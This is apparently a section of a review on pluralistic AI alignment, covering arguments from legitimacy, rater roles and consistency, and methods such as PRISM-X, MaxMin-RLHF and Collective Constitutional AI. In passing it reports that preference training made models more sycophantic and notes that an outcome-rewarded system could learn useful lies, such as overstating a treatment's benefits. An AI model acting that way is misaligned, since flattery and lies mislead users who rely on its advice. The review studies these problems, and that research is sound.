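The argument from legitimacy doesn't depend on varied judges being more accurate. Reasonable people disagree about ethics, so a developer can't justify a contested rule by proving it correct. If the people affected helped to choose the rule, that might justify it instead. Steingrüber and Baum break the most promising version of the argument into four premises:

1. Developers can coerce users through the rules they build into an AI.
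2. Without some justification, such coercion is wrong.
3. A democratic procedure can provide the justification.
4. Experts deciding alone can't avoid the problem.

They find difficulties with all four. Their example of possible coercion is an assistant that refuses to buy meat. A user who can easily buy it herself, or switch to another assistant, is no more coerced than the customer of a vegan shop. The complaint becomes serious if that assistant is the standard way of shopping. Monoculture therefore bears on legitimacy, because users gain less by switching when the available assistants are more alike. One possible remedy, which needs no vote, is to make sure that people can choose between differently aligned systems.

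The second premise requires knowing that coercion is wrong, which is hard to reconcile with the doubt that motivates the argument. A defender can reply that people are surer of some moral claims than of others. The third premise is open to the objection that every procedure needs rules, such as equal votes, that somebody might reasonably reject. Whatever everyone could accept may also be too general to guide a chatbot.

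One objection to the fourth premise is that experts could assign probabilities to rival moral theories and choose the rules that do best on average across them. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that experts and the public may each be insufficient alone. They favour combining the two and adding safeguards against monopolies and overly uniform alignment.

Hiring varied raters may still give the public little say. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that collective input should shape a system's objectives and design, not only its data. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic have started public deliberations about values, but neither has fully incorporated the results into its models.

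### What raters are for

Whether a varied pool of raters is desirable depends on why a developer consults them. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Raters can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority, like a small legislature whose decisions bind the designers even when the designers disagree.

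| Role of the raters | Who should judge | What diversity is for |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Nothing in itself |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge or experience | Noticing errors and harms that others would miss |
| Evidence about opinion | A representative sample | Measuring the community's views accurately |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Sharing power fairly |

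Diversity and representativeness can conflict. If a group makes up 1% of the population, a representative pool of 100 raters contains about one member. A developer who wants to learn how answers might harm that group could reasonably recruit twenty. But if the pool decides by voting, those twenty would have about twenty times their proportional share of the vote. Coyne notes that some people would still give a very small group extra influence because it would otherwise have none.

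Coyne classifies InstructGPT as mainly a case of extension, because its researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Recruiting in more countries while still screening raters for agreement with the designers would lose much of the variety the developer had paid for. It could also mislead the public if the company presented these raters as independent voices, because it would appear to share responsibility for decisions it still controlled.

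Coyne recommends asking different groups to judge different questions. Designers could settle matters of style, informed raters could check facts, a community sample could say what is offensive, and a representative body could decide how a model handles political controversy. This division is hard to maintain because training one trait can change another. Training models to be warmer also made them less accurate, so the people who choose a chatbot's tone may affect its accuracy without being asked to. Coyne acknowledges that someone must still decide how to weigh the groups' judgments when they conflict.

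Combining the ratings can erase the diversity a developer collected, since standard training can turn a slight majority into a near-uniform default. The loss matters most when the raters have authority. A group whose values differ consistently from the majority's could lose on question after question, so the common defence of majority rule, that people who lose one vote may win the next, may not apply to them.

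### Ratings that express no preference

All of these arguments assume that ratings express something the raters believe or want. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions even when they have no opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that the same happens when people rate AI. In the PRISM dataset, one person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Raters with the same values may also give different scores because they understand a word such as "helpful" differently, one as informative and another as emotionally supportive.

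The team also studied PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer requests. For three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent, 17% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of the prompts, but their appendix suggests a smaller effect. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters at a time and compared their verdicts with those of the whole pool. Verdicts changed on 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of the raters, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. Together, the two counts are about 18.6% of 150 prompts. If the reported figure is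 this sum, removing the inconsistent raters changed only about 11% of the verdicts.

Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by comparing how much a rater's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. But prompts on one theme aren't equally serious, so a rater who sees a large difference between a mild and a grave invasion of privacy can look inconsistent. The less consistent half of raters also judged the requests 13 points less harmful on average. Excluding them might remove noise, or it might remove people who are more permissive and draw finer distinctions, which would defeat the purpose of recruiting a varied pool. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve the resulting reward models.

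Meaningless ratings also weaken some arguments more than others. For the argument from error, random answers make each judge less accurate, but a larger pool can compensate unless the answers lean in one direction. For the argument from legitimacy, an unstable opinion doesn't obviously disqualify anyone from having a say, since elections count the votes of people who decide at the last minute. Unstable opinions are more a reason to give raters time and information before asking them than to exclude them.

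### Fixed values and coherent values

Some values arguably shouldn't depend on anyone's ratings. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, propose a fixed minimum standard that an AI should pursue competence within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Beyond that, they welcome diversity in language, conventions and trade-offs between legitimate values. They treat honesty as a limit, not as one goal among several, because a system rewarded only for good outcomes could learn to tell useful lies, such as overstating a treatment's benefits so that patients keep taking it. They consider preferences a poor guide to such limits because raters reward agreement over correction and some societies treat bribery as normal.

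Much of this evidence concerns people's reactions to particular answers. Kazeev and Phan also say that people want accurate and honest AI when they reflect, so a varied public might vote for much of the floor if asked about written principles instead. Their objection would then be to the kind of question people are asked, rather than to consulting them at all. Even with a floor, somebody would have to settle disputes such as how to treat unjust laws. Kazeev and Phan would let an AI draft a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a testimonial, and they admit that how strictly to enforce honesty is partly a practical compromise.

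Another objection is that a mixture of values may be less reliable than a coherent set. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) argues that people trust someone partly because they can predict how that person will respond to similar reasons in future. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, models trained on more similar values were more likely to return to them after a contrary reply. Mahbub and colleagues found that models generalized substantially better from more coherent examples than from less coherent ones with the same share of correct labels.

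But Mahbub and colleagues taught a model one group's values at a time. Their result is a reason not to pool conflicting judgments in a single dataset. A developer could still consult many groups and keep their judgments separate, but would need a rule for which values the model should follow when a user doesn't indicate any. Values can also be coherent without being good. If a single source's values contain a serious error, a coherent version of them could spread the error to more domains and make it harder to correct.

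## Methods of diverse supervision and their results

Differences in values can enter supervision when developers choose the judges, combine their judgments, decide what a good output looks like, or write the principles judges apply. A difference that enters at one of these points can disappear at the next, as when a developer averages varied ratings into a single score. Most experiments vary only one or two of these choices, and few test the results on subjects the judges never considered.

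### Who judges

Raters with opposed preferences might pull a model towards answers that satisfy none of them. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested whether this happens. In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries had rated chatbots' answers for the PRISM dataset. Two years later, 530 of them, from 52 countries, returned to compare four models without knowing which was which:

- a generic model, the chat version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B
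- a pooled model, the same Llama trained with DPO on everyone's PRISM ratings
- an individual model, trained on the same ratings but with a learned code for each person
- a prompted model, a Llama whose instructions described the participant

The code for person i is a block of numbers inserted before the prompt:

$$e_i = w_{i1}V_1 + w_{i2}V_2 + \dots + w_{iK}V_K$$

Everyone shares the components V₁ to V_K, and only the weights w differ from person to person. One person's ratings can therefore help predict those of people with similar tastes, which is useful because the average participant gave only about 46 ratings.

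Each participant talked to all four models about a subject of their choice, about their values, about something controversial and about their emotional wellbeing. PRISM had covered only the first three.

| Model | Gave the preferred first answer | Rating out of 100, compared with generic | Weekly price people would pay, compared with generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
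| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

The odds that a participant preferred the first answer were 1.31 times as high for the pooled model as for the generic model (95% interval 1.16 to 1.48), and 1.46 times as high for the individual model (1.30 to 1.65). The individual model led the pooled one by only 1.5 rating points, and its lead was not statistically significant in the rankings after full conversations. Kirk and colleagues conclude that training on a varied population carried no "diversity alignment tax", meaning it didn't make the model worse for individuals.

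The experiment did not include a model trained on a uniform group of raters, so it can't show that variety helped. It also doesn't show how outsiders would fare, since every participant had contributed to the training data. People who hold different values may also ask about different things, in which case pooled training could satisfy them all without settling many conflicts.

Answer length explains much of the pooled model's advantage. Its first answers averaged 355 characters, against 306 for the generic model, and every extra 100 characters went with 57% higher odds of being preferred. At that rate, 49 extra characters would raise the odds by about 25%, most of the 31% observed. The individual model's advantage remained significant after adjustment for length. The prompted model's poor results are also largely due to its short answers. Larger commercial models may make better use of a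 description of the user.

Training also made the models more sycophantic, by half a point on a ten-point scale scored by GPT-5.4, and more inclined to act like a friend, by 0.63 points. Participants gave higher ratings to responses with either trait. With length and the other measured traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher. Most participants seem to like flattery, and a varied pool can't cancel a bias that most of its members share.

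The two trained models had about the same advantage on emotional wellbeing as on the other subjects. This is one of the few tests of diverse supervision in a domain that raters hadn't judged, but it measured satisfaction rather than values. If flattery is part of what carried over to the new domain, people could be just as satisfied while getting worse advice.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, trained separate models on contrasting groups. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five answers to prompts related to gender. They then used DPO to train seven open models on equal numbers of ratings from each group, and GPT-4o-mini scored the results.

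| Groups compared | Quality trained and measured | Difference between the models |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals minus conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black raters | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Women minus men | Toxicity | −0.035 |

These differences are real but small. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings cut toxicity by 0.243, about seven times the difference between training on women's feedback and training on men's. The results also don't show that one group has better values. Conservative and Black participants had rated the same answers as more emotionally aware than liberal and white participants did, so their ratings may have given the models less to correct. Members of the same group also often disagreed.

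Ali and colleagues tested each group's model on the quality it hadn't trained on and found no significant differences between groups. They conclude that the raters' values don't cause unintended changes elsewhere. But in another of their experiments, training on toxicity alone raised emotional awareness by 0.068, nearly as much as training on emotional awareness itself (0.083), and training on emotional awareness cut toxicity by about 0.146. So there was considerable spillover, but it seems to have come from something all the groups' ratings had in common. Both qualities concerned the same kind of prompt, so the study doesn't show what would happen on a different subject.

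### How judgments are combined

Ali and colleagues also compared ways of handling disagreement between raters, who gave different scores to about 85% of the answers they judged in common. Each method produced a different training set from the same toxicity ratings.

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | −0.158 |
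| Take one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating provides about three times as much data as taking one rating per answer, and keeping only unanimous ratings discards most of the answers. The amount of data can't explain all of the results, because averaging also leaves one rating per answer and did nearly as well as keeping every rating. A minority's strong objection changes an average but not a majority vote. The outcome was lower toxicity, which most people want, so the experiment doesn't show that the trained models could express the minority's view on anything.

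*MaxMin-RLHF* keeps groups apart for longer. It learns a separate reward model for each group, then trains one language model to do as well as possible for whichever group is worst off:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{u} \; F_u(\pi)$$

Here π is the language model's policy and F_u(π) is the average score that group u's reward model gives its answers. Training also includes the usual penalty for moving away from the earlier model. The method doesn't need to know who belongs to which group:

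1. The developer decides how many groups there are and starts with one reward model for each.
2. The program assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices.
3. It retrains each reward model on its assigned raters, then repeats the assignment until the groups settle.
4. At each step of preference optimization, it finds the group with the lowest average score and updates the language model to raise that score.

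Distributional preference learning, by contrast, records that judges disagree about an answer without sorting them into groups.

Suppose 80% of people prefer secular comfort after a death and 20% prefer religious comfort. A developer can choose among three policies, with these invented scores:

| Policy | Group 1 (80%) | Group 2 (20%) | Average person | Worst-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secular comfort | 10 | 1 | 8.2 | 1 |
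| Religious comfort | 2 | 9 | 3.4 | 2 |
| Some of each | 6 | 5 | 5.8 | 5 |

Maximizing the average score selects secular comfort, while maximizing the worst-off group's score selects the mixture, which lowers the majority's score by four points and raises the minority's by four.

The result depends on how the developer divides people into groups. Suppose half of group 2 likes the mixture as much as a fully religious reply and gives it 9, while the other half finds it half-hearted and gives it 1. The group's average is still 5. But if the developer treats the two halves as separate groups, the mixture's lowest score falls to 1. Religious comfort then wins because its lowest score is 2, even though it is the reply that four fifths of people like least.

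Comparisons also can't show where each group's scale begins, because only differences in score affect the predicted choices. If all of group 2's original scores were ten points higher, group 1 would be the worst-off group under every policy, and secular comfort would win. The developer therefore has to choose a common starting point, such as each group's score for the model before training.

In the main experiment, GPT-4 simulated 80 raters in two groups of 40. After four rounds the program had assigned every rater to the correct group, though the researchers had set the number of groups to two. The table shows how often GPT-4 chose the trained model's answers over those of the original 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over three datasets.

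| Method | Larger group's preferences | Smaller group's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, ten raters to one | 55% | 45% |
| One reward model, equal groups | 55% | 53% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57% | 57% |

The middle row is probably the fairer comparison, because the groups used to learn the separate reward models were equal in size. In that row, the improvement for the second group is about four points, which could be due to chance with only 50 test prompts per dataset. The experiment didn't test whether protection for a group extends to subjects its members never judged.

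Real groups may also be harder to separate than simulated ones. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each of their participants. GPT-4o reproduced the participants' overall ranking of the four models, but when it read a participant's real conversations, it picked that person's favourite 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Participants' own ratings matched their stated favourite 69% of the time. When GPT-4o held the conversations itself, it ranked the model in the first position best 45% of the time and the model in the last position best 7% of the time.

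### What the model should output

Even if training preserves several groups' values, a developer must decide how a single model should express them, for example when someone asks whether their widowed father should move in with them or into a care home. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three forms of pluralism.

- **Overton pluralism:** the model presents every reasonable answer. It explains the case for family care, for professional care and for arrangements in between. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable.
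- **Steerable pluralism:** the model answers from a perspective that someone specifies. If the user says that duty to parents comes first, the model reasons from that duty.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would. If 60% of that population would take the father in, the model recommends this in 60 of 100 conversations.

In symbols, let M be the model, x the question and y an answer:

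$$M(x) = W(x), \qquad M(x, a) \text{ reflects } a, \qquad P_M(y \mid x) = P_G(y \mid x)$$

W(x) is the set of reasonable answers, a is the specified perspective, and P_G gives the share of population G that would give each answer.

A model can satisfy one definition of pluralism and fail another. An ideal Overton model might give every user the same survey of opinion, so a test that repeats the question would find no variety. A distributional model would vary its answers across conversations, but each user might hear only one view and not realize that chance partly determined which one. A steerable model can serve people who know what to ask for, but it still needs a default for everyone else.

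Each form also requires a decision that people could dispute. For Overton pluralism, the decision is which answers are reasonable, and an overly broad list makes weak positions look as credible as strong ones. For steerable pluralism, it is which perspectives to allow, and a broad label such as a nationality can produce a stereotype. For distributional pluralism, it is which population to match, and faithfully copying that population's views would include its harmful opinions. Sorensen and colleagues suggest combining the forms, for example by matching a population's views only within a reasonable range.

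Researchers have tried methods for Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier system, Modular Pluralism, in which one model summarizes answers from several others that represent different communities. The paper's own method trains a single small model to cover those perspectives itself. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists personalized reward models as a route to steerable pluralism, and the individual model in PRISM-X is closely related. For distributional pluralism, researchers mostly compare models' answers with opinion surveys, while stance-distribution matching trains a model towards a mix of stances that the developer chooses.

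There is little evidence about how any of these forms carries over to domains where no one judged the model's answers. PRISM-X tested personalization on one new subject. In experiments by Dierking and colleagues, a loss of steerability spread to new subjects. Sorensen and colleagues propose training on survey answers to match a population, but say it is unclear how well this would carry over to new questions. No one appears to have tested whether a model that learns to present several views on politics would also do so in medical advice.

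### Who writes the principles

A developer can also seek variety in the written rules. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, an AI judge compares answers using a list of principles called a constitution, and the model is trained on the judge's choices. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) had the public write the list. Their 1,002 participants were American adults, representative in age, gender, income and region, though the researchers excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The team removed duplicates and unusable entries, leaving 275 statements.

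A program divided the participants into two opinion groups according to their votes, and the team ranked the statements by group-aware consensus:

$$GAC(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree with } s \mid \text{group } g)$$

Each statement's score is the product of the shares of each group that agree with it. The team kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's constitution at the time, which put the cutoff at 0.723. With two groups, a statement that 86% of each group agree with scores 0.74 and passes, while one that 90% of one group and 40% of the other agree with scores 0.36 and fails, even if most participants support it.

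*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. The formula partly avoids this problem, because a group that mostly disagrees can block a statement. But it protects only groups that the program identifies, so a small minority inside a large group cannot block anything. The result also depends on the number of groups. A statement with 90% support in each of two groups scores 0.81 and passes, but with the same support in each of four groups it scores 0.66 and fails.

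The rule also limits the constitution to values people already agree on, so the AI judge has to settle divisive questions without the public's guidance. Huang and colleagues likewise left conflicts between principles to the model.

About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public's version placed more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour. The team trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including disability, and did equally well in mathematics and general knowledge.

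Although a more representative group wrote its principles, the public model's answers to political survey questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every American political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model refusing more often to give an opinion, probably because of the principles about impartiality. The public may have wanted this, since people can hold strong opinions and still prefer a chatbot that doesn't give any.

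Participants voted on principles, not on answers in particular domains, so the bias and political tests show effects beyond what participants judged directly. The tests don't show which principle caused which effect. *C3AI* (2025) reported that researchers had not yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any specific principle in its constitution.

In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI consulted the public about its existing Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each ranked four answers per prompt for 5 to 20 prompts. Three of the four answers were designed to express different opinions, much like the candidates that Zhang and colleagues produced with negatively correlated sampling. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers by applying the Spec.

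Participants agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's staff decided which to adopt. According to LLMBase's news summary *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI revised its guidance on political content but did not adopt proposals to allow tailored political content and erotica for adults. OpenAI explained that participants had judged single answers without considering wider risks such as large-scale targeted political persuasion.

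In Coyne's terms, these participants supplied evidence about opinion but had no authority. The company focused on preferences the crowd shared and did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched their intentions. It also compared participants' rankings with a reading of the document rather than with models trained on the old and new versions. The project therefore provides no evidence about how the changes affected model behaviour, in the judged domains or in others.

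### Pluralist rules from a single document

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, mostly prohibitions, which users and developers cannot override, from defaults, which they can. On contested questions the default is objectivity, and only an explicit instruction can override it. Under the Spec, a model should also generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum. All users therefore get OpenAI's idea of an objective answer by default, but they can usually get a one-sided essay if they ask for one.

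Anthropic relies more on judgment than on rules in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. Where ethical traditions disagree, the company wants Claude to emphasize cooperation, compromise and conduct that people with very different views could accept. By default, Claude should keep its opinions on divisive political issues to itself.

The same document warns about narrow rules. If Anthropic taught Claude always to recommend professional help when a conversation turned emotional, even when this didn't serve the user, Claude might come to see itself as the kind of entity that protects itself first, which could affect its behaviour on other subjects. This warning applies the persona hypothesis to rule-writing and gives a reason for the policy, but it isn't an experimental result. OpenAI similarly acknowledges that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended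 reasons and then behave differently in new situations. In response, it publishes its rules and uses a small set of examples to test models against as many of them as possible. These tests can reveal a failure to follow the Spec, but they can't show whether a more pluralist document would have spread different values.

Dozens of people at OpenAI have written parts of the Model Spec, and both companies' documents allow for users who disagree with each other. But such a document can still act as a single feedback source in training, because a judge, usually an AI, has to decide what objectivity requires in an answer about abortion, taxes or vaccines, and then applies the same reading to every subject. OpenAI concedes that its sentence about the opinion spectrum is open to many interpretations and that the rankings depend on which model applies the Spec. Adding authors will correct a mistaken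 reading only if they notice the mistake.

Pluralist content changes which values spread from the document, but those values still come from one source. A model that learns to present both sides of a political dispute may also do so when one side is plainly wrong. Someone who thinks a moral question has a clear answer could reasonably see a balanced reply as a rejection of their view. If two companies adopt the same tolerant default, their models also become more alike.

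To draw the rules from several sources, a developer would need more than separate authors. Different communities could write their own documents, different judges could interpret them, and users could choose among the resulting defaults. OpenAI describes its 2025 changes as an update to "a single set of defaults" and mentions several sets as a possibility for future work. A developer could run a simpler experiment to show how much the judge matters, by training copies of one model on the same document with different AI judges and comparing the copies on subjects that neither the document's examples nor the training prompts cover.
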